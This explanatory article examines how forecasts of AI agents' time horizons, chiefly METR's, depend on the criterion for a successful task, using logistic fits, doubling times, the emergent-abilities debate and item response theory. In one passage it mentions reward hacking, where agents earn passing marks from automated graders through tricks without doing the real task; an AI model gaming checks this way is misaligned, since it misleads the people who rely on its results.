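# How much AI capability forecasts depend on what counts as success

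## What do time-horizon forecasts measure, and where does the definition of success enter?

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line, that let it work through a job in many steps without a person directing each one. Its time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated rate, usually half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. An agent with a time horizon of one hour should finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones.

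METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated it for 13 frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth this steady is easy to extrapolate, and many forecasts of AI autonomy more or less do so, extending the trend line to estimate when the time horizon will reach a week of human work, then a month.

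Every time-horizon forecast depends on a rule for deciding whether an agent has completed a task. In METR's work, a computer program usually applies the rule, often by running tests on the agent's code. A stricter rule might also require that the software's maintainers would accept the code, or that the output would match a professional's. Applied to the same work, a stricter rule can't raise the number of successes and will usually lower it. The forecast dates depend heavily on whether it also slows the measured rate of progress, which is much less obvious.

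### From passes and failures to a horizon

The method starts with a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks that each come with instructions, starting files and a scoring function. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a suite of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take a person from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems from a suite called RE-Bench, which take about eight hours each. For example, one nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a Python tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

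People are then timed doing the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and paid bonuses for success and for speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. When a task has no usable human attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29% in the suite that METR used for most of 2026.

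These people were also new to the work. On a small set of issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A one-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer an hour, and someone who knows the project may need only a few minutes.

Next the agents attempt every task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper), and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. For many tasks the scoring function returns only those two results. Where it returns a score on a continuous scale, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. On RE-Bench the threshold is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An attempt that falls just short of the threshold counts as zero, the same as one that achieved nothing.

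To see how these marks produce a horizon, suppose an agent attempts six tasks eight times each. Two graders mark the same 48 outputs, one by a lenient rule and one by a strict rule.

| Human time of the task | Passes out of 8, lenient | Passes out of 8, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8 | 7 |
| 4 minutes | 7 | 6 |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 2 |
| 64 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 1 | 0 |
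| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0 | 0 |

The analyst fits a logistic curve to each column. On a logarithmic scale of task length, this S-shaped curve falls from a nearly 100% estimated chance of success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The fit determines where the curve crosses 50% and how steeply it falls. For the lenient column, it crosses 50% at 32 minutes, which is the agent's time horizon. The suite contains no 32-minute task. The horizon is estimated from the whole pattern of passes and failures, so a few odd results on one task needn't matter much.

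In the strict column, the crossing comes at about 8 minutes, a quarter of the horizon in the other column, even though the agent and its outputs are the same in both.

METR's real fit gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, but the logic is the same. The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and drew a straight line through the points. The slope of that line gives the doubling time, the time in which the horizon of the best models doubles, which was 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249). Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in fitting the individual curves. METR observed the exponential growth rather than building it into the method, and extrapolating it assumes that it will continue. Kwa and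 colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, which it reached between late 2028 and early 2031.

### Shorter doubling times and longer tasks

METR's later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, though they don't all cover the same years. In January 2026 METR released a second version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

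The drop in doubling time from seven months to 4.3 months has two causes. A good part of it comes from looking only at recent models, since the original suite gave 165 days for the period since 2023. The new tasks account for the rest. For the period since 2019, both suites give 196 days, though the new suite's figure uses the old estimates for early models that METR did not retest. For models since 2024, the new suite gives 89 days.

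The latest revision came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. The doubling time cited since then, 3.6 months, comes from press coverage. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes it from The Information, which also reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR also added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

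By then, the strongest models were passing nearly every task in the older suite, which left too few failures to locate the task length at which they fail half the time. From May 2026, METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The human completion times were also least reliable for the long tasks, since only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times and the other 26 had estimates.

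*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for the chance that growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast already looked far too low, but the interval was too wide to show precisely how capable the new model was.

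### Three choices behind one number

People who debate whether time horizons overstate AI capability often conflate three choices: what counts as a successful attempt, how often the agent must succeed, and which tasks are in the suite.

The success criterion is the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. A stricter criterion passes fewer of the same outputs. METR relies mostly on an automated grader, a program that marks each attempt as passed or failed. Agents sometimes get a passing mark through a trick without doing the real task, which is called reward hacking, so METR's reviewers also look at suspicious runs and change the marks where they see fit.

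The success criterion also affects the human times, because these come only from successful attempts and the same scoring function is used for people and agents. In the 2025 data, about 460 human attempts at HCAST tasks yielded 286 usable successes. If the criterion had required tidy, documented code that a maintainer would accept, some of those people would presumably have needed longer and others would have failed. A researcher who marks AI outputs more strictly but keeps the old human times will therefore get a shorter horizon than if the people had also worked to the stricter standard.

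The reliability threshold is how often the agent must succeed. Changing it only changes where we read the curve, and every mark stays the same. The invented agent above has a lenient horizon of 32 minutes at 50% and about 10 minutes at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks, or that it succeeds half the time at every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks fell into which group could delegate with more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify, but often nobody knows this in advance.

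The make-up of the suite can matter more than either of these. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR estimated that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the agent works from what is on the screen. But the choice of suite determines which kinds of work are tested, and how good an attempt must be and how dependable the agent must be are still separate choices.

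In practice, the choices tend to change together. METR's November update added new kinds of tasks and, for some of them, used human scorers instead of programs, so a difference between those results and the older ones has at least two possible causes. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the success criterion is to score the same outputs under two different criteria, as in the table above.

### Level and growth rate

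A stricter criterion for success can lower a trend line's level, the capability measured at a given date. It can also change the growth rate, or how fast measured capability rises from one model release to the next.

In the example, the strict rule cut the agent's horizon to a quarter, which is two doublings. If it did the same to every model, old and new, the strict trend would be lower than the lenient one but grow at the same rate. Its forecast for every milestone would be later by the time two doublings take, whether the milestone is a week of work or a year. If the strict rule instead cut the horizons of older models by half and those of the newest to an eighth, the strict trend would also grow more slowly, and the gap between the two forecasts would be larger for more distant milestones.

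METR has always been more confident in the growth rate of time horizons than in the horizon of any single model. Kwa and colleagues reason that most errors affect all models together. For example, a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon. Outside work on human completion times supports this view. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

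That is reassuring about human times, but it doesn't show that the growth rate would hold up equally well under a different success criterion. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change even the doubling time and that the available data could not test. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the error would mostly affect recent models, because only they get far into the long tasks.

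A stricter criterion could be just as uneven, because a maintainer may have few objections to a ten-line fix but many to a week's worth of new code, even when both pass their tests.

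## When does a stricter criterion change the growth rate as well as the level?

Whether a stricter rule slows the trend or only lowers it depends on how the rule's effect varies with task length and model release date. The answer can be derived exactly from the logistic curve used to calculate the time horizon.

The S-shaped curve becomes a straight line when the vertical axis shows log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, an 80% chance about 1.4 and a 95% chance about 2.9. With a term for the model's release date, the line is:

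log-odds of success = a + d × release date − b × log₂(human time)

The number b is the length slope, the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. For a task of fixed length, d is the yearly rise in log-odds as newer models come out, and a sets the starting point. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) fits an equation of this form to workers' ratings of AI output. METR fits each model's curve separately and then fits a trend to the horizons. This gives the same equation if all models share one length slope and their horizons grow exponentially.

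A shared slope is a reasonable assumption. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, and the one that uses the same slope for every model best predicted held-out results. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 26 models.

To find the horizon at a success rate q, set the left-hand side to the log-odds of q, written logit q, and solve for human time:

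log₂(horizon) = (a + d × release date − logit q) / b

The numerator grows by d each year, so the horizon doubles d/b times a year and the doubling time is b/d years. Neither a nor q appears in that ratio, so a criterion that changes only a changes the level but not the growth rate. A criterion that changes b or d also changes the growth rate, unless it changes both in the same proportion.

### Illustrative cases

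Suppose that under a lenient criterion b is 0.6 and d is 1.8 a year, which gives a doubling time of four months. These numbers are invented but close to real ones. For example, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons implies a b of about 0.7. Let the lenient horizon start at one hour. The table shows how several strict criteria would change it.

| Criterion (all illustrative) | Horizon at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Doubling time |
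|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 4 months |
| Strict: log-odds 1.7 lower everywhere | 8 minutes | 67 minutes | 9 hours | 4 months |
| Strict: 1.7 lower on one-hour tasks, b = 0.4 | 3 minutes | 71 minutes | 27 hours | 2.7 months |
| Strict: 1.7 lower at the start, d = 0.9 | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 67 minutes | 8 months |
| Strict: accepts 60% of lenient passes | 9 minutes | 75 minutes | 10 hours | 4 months |
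| Strict: accepts 60%, rising to 80% | 9 minutes | 2.8 hours | 35 hours | about 3 months |

A uniform penalty of 1.7 on the log-odds of success shortens the horizon by 1.7/0.6, or 2.8 doublings, which is a factor of about seven. This is roughly the gap observed when maintainers, rather than tests, judge AI-written code. The strict trend runs about 11 months behind the lenient one.

This is the pattern to expect when a strict criterion only requires more of the same quality. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pass/fail benchmark as the chance that a continuous quality score exceeds a threshold. If that score rises steadily with release date and falls steadily with task length, a higher threshold lowers a and changes nothing else. A strict criterion changes the growth rate only if it measures a different quality, such as readability, that improves at a different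 rate in newer models or declines at a different rate as tasks get longer.

If the stricter criterion lowers the length slope b to 0.4, each doubling of task length reduces the log-odds of success by less, so the same yearly gain in log-odds adds more doublings to the horizon. The strict horizon starts far lower than the lenient one but grows faster, doubling every 2.7 months. A reviewer could produce this pattern by rejecting many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a missing comment.

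The strict horizon can't grow faster than the lenient one forever. In this example the two meet at 362 hours, a little under three years in, and after that the strict criterion would pass more work than the lenient one, which is impossible. The strict curve must therefore get steeper at some length, and anyone who extrapolates the fast early growth will forecast dates that are too early.

A maintainer who objects more to long pieces of work has the opposite effect. If that raises b to 0.8, the doubling time becomes 5.3 months. A required success rate that varies with task length can also change the effective slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the rate that humans achieve at each length. Because that rate falls on longer tasks, the resulting horizon grows faster.

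If the strict log-odds rise more slowly, by only 0.9 with each year of new models, the doubling time increases to eight months, and the sevenfold gap at the start becomes 57-fold after two years. But a small d does not by itself mean that the horizon grows slowly. A criterion that halved both d and b would halve the yearly gain in log-odds on every task and still leave the doubling time at four months.

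**A fixed share of passes.** Suppose a maintainer accepts half of the work that passes the tests, however long the task. The strict success rate is then 50% on tasks the agent always passes and lower on harder ones, so no model has a 50% strict horizon, however much models improve.

If the accepted share s is above one half, a strict horizon exists at the task length where the lenient success rate is 0.5/s. It is shorter than the lenient horizon by −ln(2s − 1)/b doublings, which is 2.7 doublings when s is 0.6 and 0.9 when s is 0.8. So if the share of passing work that maintainers accept rises from 60% to 80%, the strict horizon gains about 1.8 doublings more than the lenient one, and grows faster than it while the share is rising.

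This formula is very sensitive to the share when the share is close to 50%. At 55%, the strict horizon is 14 times shorter than the lenient one, and at 51% it is about 90 times shorter. We could infer almost nothing about the strict horizon from a study that measured the share at 55%, give or take five points.

### Trouble with short tasks

A plain logistic curve can't represent a ceiling like this, because it approaches 100% on short enough tasks. It therefore crosses 50% somewhere, and an analyst who fitted it to the maintainer's half-accepted work would obtain a horizon that doesn't exist. One of the alternatives METR tried does include a mild ceiling, multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks.

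Even a few failures on short tasks can distort the fit. In one test, METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it dropped more steeply.

A strict grader who failed those few easy attempts but agreed with a lenient grader about everything else would report a 50% horizon a third longer, despite recording fewer passes. The effect was this large only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the end of the task suite, where few long tasks constrain the fitted curve. But the newest models are usually in that position, and they strongly influence the estimated growth rate.

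### How to tell a change of level from a change of growth

The uniform penalty and the constant 60% share leave the growth rate unchanged for the same reason. In each case, the lenient success rate determines the strict one by a rule that doesn't vary with the model or task length. The strict 50% horizon is therefore the lenient horizon at a higher reliability threshold, about 85% for the uniform penalty and 83% for the constant share. Changing the threshold doesn't alter the doubling time, so the strict and lenient horizons grow at the same rate.

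Plotting strict success rates against lenient ones, with separate points for old and new models and for short and long tasks, can show whether strictness changes the growth rate in real data. If all the points lie on one curve, strictness affects only the level. If newer models get fewer strict passes than older ones at the same lenient pass rate, the strict trend is growing more slowly.

The argument assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated that relationship from the data and found it close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model needs little improvement to get through that flat stretch, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

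A flat stretch can make growth rates differ even when the strict criterion imposes the same penalty everywhere. In the table above, that penalty puts the strict horizon at 8 minutes when the lenient one is at an hour. If the real curve is flat around 8 minutes, the strict horizon will rise rapidly for a while and the lenient one won't, even though the models are improving equally fast by either standard. Nguyen and Fithian note that there may be new flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than the current ones. The lenient trend would reach those stretches first.

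### Percentage points, failure rates and doublings

So far growth has meant growth in the horizon, but many people instead track the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. The same line also shows how fast that rate rises. If p is the current success rate, it rises by d × p × (1 − p) a year. When d is 1.8, that is 45 percentage points a year at a success rate of 50% but only 16 at 90%. The failure rate halves in about ln 2/(d × p) years, which is nine months when p is 50% and approaches five months as p nears 100%. Neither formula includes the length slope b.

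Take the uniform penalty again and look at one-hour tasks. Under the lenient criterion, success goes from 50% to 86% to 97% over two years. Under the strict one it goes from 15% to 52% to 87%. In the second year the measures disagree about which is growing faster:

| Second year (illustrative) | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the horizon | 3 doublings | 3 doublings |
| Rise in success on one-hour tasks | 11.5 points | 34.5 points |
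| Failure rate at the end, as a share of the rate at the start | 19% | 27% |

The same yearly gain in log-odds leads to different comparisons depending on the metric. Progress under the strict criterion is three times as fast as under the lenient one when measured in percentage points, slower when measured by the failure rate, and equally fast when measured by the horizon.

A constant acceptance share can mislead in the other direction. If maintainers always accept 60% of passing work, the gap between the lenient and strict success rates is always 40% of the lenient rate, so it widens as that rate rises. On one-hour tasks, it grows from 20 percentage points to 34 and then to 39. The two horizons stay in exactly the same ratio, even though a chart of the success rates would seem to show models falling further short of maintainers' standards.

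The disagreement between measures also appears in real data. Mertens and colleagues collected over 60,000 ratings of AI responses to text-based work tasks from people with experience in the relevant jobs. For frontier models, the log-odds that a response was usable without edits fell by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length and rose by 0.411 a year. The fall is 0.093 per doubling of length, and dividing that by 0.411 gives the doubling time they report, 0.226 years or 2.7 months.

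That is about twice as fast as on METR's original suite, where the horizon doubled every 165 days for models since 2023. However, success in the workers' ratings rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and failure rates took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Kwa and colleagues found that success on METR's tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025, or about 17 a year, so progress on the job tasks looks about half as fast in percentage points. The studies differ in their tasks and graders as well as their criteria. The two measures give opposite rankings because the workers' ratings depend only weakly on task length, so b is small, which shortens the doubling time.

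Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates because a nearly flat curve that shifts up slightly implies an extremely short doubling time, even though AI can do hardly any more of the work than before. A short doubling time does deserve some suspicion when the curve behind it is flat. But measuring progress in percentage points makes steady improvement look like a slowdown once success rates get high. Success rates are better for estimating how much of today's work AI could take over, while forecasting when agents will manage month-long projects requires the horizon and its assumptions.

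### An earlier dispute about sudden progress

Researchers had a similar argument about metrics a few years earlier. Several papers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abruptness mostly came from how researchers scored the answers.

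Language models produce text in small units called tokens. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent. A metric that requires the whole answer to be right gives a score of p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, this score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05. On the all-or-nothing metric, the model seems to fail almost every time for a long period and then improve suddenly, even though its accuracy on each token improved gradually.

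Schaeffer and colleagues had models of the GPT-3 family do two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same outputs in two ways. When the whole answer had to be right, performance on longer answers jumped at the largest model sizes. Performance improved smoothly with size when they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer. When they added more test questions, the smaller models, which had appeared to score zero, did better than chance.

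The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, where two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored multiple-choice answers by the probability the model gave each option instead of marking them right or wrong.

The mathematics of requiring every token to be right also applies to task horizons. If a maintainer has five independent requirements, each as hard for the agent as passing the tests, the agent must meet each one 87% of the time to satisfy all five half the time. With b at 0.6, that cuts the horizon about ninefold. The doubling time doesn't change, because p⁵ depends only on p.

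Later work found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance rose sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level, on continuous metrics as well as accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points and found that their results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score.

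Critics also objected to how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula Schaeffer and colleagues used gives this sequence a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is a rise of 70 percentage points.

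A pass mark can make progress appear to jump, but some jumps are real, and rescoring the same outputs is a good way to tell the difference. Kwa and colleagues did something similar for METR's trend. Progress in 2024 and early 2025 seemed faster than the long-run rate whether they used pass/fail or continuous scores. The speed-up was hard to distinguish from noise in either case, but the pass marks don't seem to have produced it.

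### Gaps that close by one measure and widen by another

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually catch up with those whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the big spenders' effective computing power grows faster. They find that the answer depends on whether the measure of performance has an upper limit.

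If a measure of performance has an upper limit, as a success rate does at 100%, the gap between two developers must eventually shrink to nothing, because both end up near the limit. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Time horizons appear to grow far faster than that. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's data and a hypothetical developer that follows the same trend at a slower pace. The gap in time horizon keeps growing, while the gap in success rates on tasks of a fixed length grows at first and later shrinks.

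They describe two software engineers who both use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct at each check. Once the success rate is near 100%, a better model makes little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can manage with a tolerable error rate, and so benefits from every improvement.

The same thing happens with two criteria that improve at different speeds. In the example where d is 0.9 under the strict criterion, the gap in success on one-hour tasks is 35 percentage points at the start, 55 after a year, 45 after two and 13 after four. Over those four years, the ratio of the lenient horizon to the strict one rises from 7 to 456. Someone who looked only at one-hour tasks would conclude, correctly for those tasks, that success under the strict criterion had nearly caught up with success under the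 lenient one.

A bounded measure can often be converted into an unbounded one. For example, a success rate can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it (two for 99%, three for 99.9%) has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues also use a simple model to connect error rates to horizons. If a task consists of independent steps and the agent makes a fatal error on each with a small probability ε, it will finish half of the tasks that are about 0.69/ε steps long. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

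In this model, if the rate of fatal errors per step is always twice as high under the strict criterion as under the lenient one, the strict horizon is half as long at every date but grows at the same rate. It grows more slowly only if the strict error rate falls more slowly than the lenient one as newer models come out. For example, if the lenient error rate halves every four months and the strict one every eight, the lenient horizon doubles every four months and the strict one every eight.

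## What can item response theory show about growth under different criteria?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that educational researchers developed to compare pupils who sat different exam papers and had different examiners. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions, or items, from the same set of results. AI evaluation has a similar problem, since old and new models rarely attempt all the same tasks and some graders are stricter than others.

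In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that a pupil gets an item right depends on only two numbers:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* defines an item's difficulty as the ability at which half of the respondents answer correctly. A pupil with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

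Some items separate strong pupils from weak ones better than others do. A badly worded question, for example, may catch out both. A common extension of Rasch's model therefore gives each item a discrimination as well:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

If all three items have a discrimination of 2, the same pupil's chances are 50%, 88% and 12%. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 50%, 62% and 38%, so a pupil's ability predicts the result much less well.

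METR's method is a version of item response theory in which AI models are the test-takers and the time a task takes humans is the measure of its difficulty. A stricter success criterion makes the same task a harder item. If that is its only effect, measured capability will grow at the same rate under strict and lenient criteria.

### Grades and graders

Pass/fail marks discard information about how good an answer was. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, extended item response theory to items with several grades, using a reasoning test that 883 pupils near Tokyo had taken in 1960. In one puzzle, the pupils had to work out which digit each letter stood for. Of these pupils, 202 solved it completely, another 187 found only the first two digits, and 494 did not get that far. An examiner who accepted the first two digits would pass 44%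 of the pupils, and one who required the whole solution would pass 23%.

In Samejima's graded response model, each grade has its own threshold on a single ability scale. For this puzzle the thresholds were 0.21 and 1.02, on a scale where the average pupil scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In the logistic form of the model, the log-odds of reaching a grade are:

log-odds of reaching the grade = discrimination × (ability − threshold for that grade)

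Every grade of an item has the same discrimination, so the log-odds of meeting the lenient and strict criteria always differ by the discrimination times the distance between the two thresholds. That difference doesn't depend on ability, so when a pupil improves, their log-odds rise equally under both criteria.

The two curves have equal discrimination partly because the strict curve can never rise above the lenient one, and logistic curves with different discriminations always cross. Curves with different discriminations can therefore describe the two criteria only over a limited range of ability.

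Samejima restricted the model to problems that need the same kind of reasoning throughout. If a problem combines different kinds of reasoning, each may have its own discrimination. A second letter puzzle in the same test seems to have combined them, because pupils could get its first step by trial and error. The model predicted that about five of the pupils who had solved only two or three of 12 other items would complete the first step and stop there, but 32 did, so success at that step was a poor guide to ability. An automated grader might have the same weakness if an agent can satisfy it by trial and error.

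Graders are a further source of variation. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, gave each grader a severity, which lowers the log-odds in the same way as a harder item does. In their many-facet Rasch model, the log-odds of getting one grade rather than the grade just below it are:

log-odds = ability − item difficulty − grader severity − height of the step between the two grades

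Item response theory can adjust scores for the severity of the judges. In a professional exam for laboratory technicians, 15 judges rated 287 candidates, and the judges' estimated severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 on the model's scale. One candidate with a raw score of 25 had a slightly higher estimated ability than another with 33, because the first had stricter judges. The adjustment was possible because the judges rotated among candidates and items, which linked all the ratings. An AI study could create a similar link by having this year's reviewers also mark some of last year's outputs. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether low scores came from a stricter reviewer or a weaker model.

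The choice between the two approaches to grades matters for growth rates when a rubric has three or more grades. Samejima's thresholds concern the odds of reaching a grade or better, while the many-facet model builds on Masters's partial credit model, which compares neighbouring grades. *A rasch model for partial credit scoring* explains the difference. In the partial credit model, one unit of extra ability adds about 1 to a very weak AI model's log-odds of reaching at least the middle of three grades, but almost 2 to its log-odds of reaching the top one. For a very strong AI model, these figures are reversed. A strict pass mark could therefore make growth appear faster or slower even though there is only one ability. This problem does not arise with pass/fail marks.

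### Testing for different growth rates

Item response models can be used to test directly whether a stricter criterion changes growth. Two or more generations of AI models attempt the same tasks, and graders mark every output by both a lenient and a strict criterion. An analyst then fits the marks with a threshold for each criterion and a term that lets the distance between the thresholds change with release date. If that term is close to zero, the strict criterion lowers the success rate but doesn't change its growth in log-odds. If the distance widens for newer models, success is growing more slowly under the strict criterion than under the lenient one.

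The gap could widen because the strict criterion measures a second ability, such as writing readable code, that has improved less than the ability to pass tests. It could also widen because the two criteria differ in discrimination. These explanations have different consequences for time horizons. In the invented example below, three models came out a year apart. Their log-odds of success under the lenient criterion rise by 1.5 with each release and fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length.

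| Criterion (all illustrative) | Oldest model, 1-hour tasks | Middle model, 1-hour tasks | Newest model, 1-hour tasks | Newest model, 4-hour tasks | Doublings of the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 27% | 62% | 88% | 69% | 2.5 |
| Strict, same ability and discrimination | 5% | 18% | 50% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Strict, same ability but half the discrimination | 5% | 10% | 18% | 11% | 2.5 |
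| Strict, second ability that grows half as fast | 5% | 10% | 18% | 6% | 1.25 |

When ability and discrimination are the same, the strict log-odds are 2 lower for every model.

Halving the discrimination gives exactly the same results on one-hour tasks as using a second ability that grows half as fast, and the two differ only on the four-hour tasks. Halving the discrimination halves the effects of both task length and release date, so the horizon's doubling time doesn't change. The slower second ability halves only the yearly gain, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

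A study that graded one set of similar tasks could therefore find slower growth in log-odds without showing whether time horizons were growing more slowly. To show that, it would need tasks of several lengths and another term that lets the distance between thresholds vary with length. This term would capture any tendency for maintainers to be harder to satisfy on long tasks.

This requires a modest amount of data. With 200 independent attempts by each model on one-hour tasks, the standard error for the difference in growth between the oldest and newest models would be at most about 0.5. That difference is 1.5 in the example with slower strict growth, so it would be fairly clear. With 50 attempts per model, the standard error is nearly twice as large, and the result could easily be ambiguous.

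Repeating the same few tasks is a poor way to reach 200, because several attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of several tasks. If attempts were independent, METR's usual curve would predict that a model passes all or fails all of its attempts at a task in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83%.

### The closest existing studies

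No published study appears to have run this test on AI agents across successive releases, but several have used parts of the method for other purposes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the graded response model to study how consistently language models judge other outputs. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted many-facet models to hate speech ratings from nine language models and found that the models differed from people in severity. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) finds that a coding agent's ability is the sum of its language model's ability and that of its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools. Separating the two would help in comparing releases, which often come with new scaffolds, but the study doesn't involve a change of criterion.

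*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports monthly trends in reviewers' scores for an agent in production, adjusted for who did the reviewing. The share of cases in which reviewers deducted points for conversation structure fell by about 9 percentage points a month, while the share for interruption handling barely changed. Different aspects of quality can evidently improve at different speeds. But these are separate items on a rubric, and the data come from one deployed system over a period of months. Several other items, such as coherence, already had perfect scores in about 99% of cases and could hardly improve.

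Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, came closest, although their aim was to estimate how long a task takes a person from AI results alone, since timing people is slow and expensive. They combined results from METR's original 170 tasks with those from four other benchmarks, and estimated a difficulty and a discrimination for each task. On the METR tasks, difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit), and each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They used that line to convert difficulties on the other benchmarks into hours.

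One of those benchmarks, MLE-bench, consists of past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. For each of 38 competitions, Liu and colleagues counted three results as separate items: submitting a valid entry, scoring above the median, and winning a medal. The estimated human time ranged from under a minute to several hours for valid entries, and from 4 to 64 hours for most medals. Comparing these times gives an estimate of how much longer a task would have to be to add as much difficulty as the stricter criterion does.

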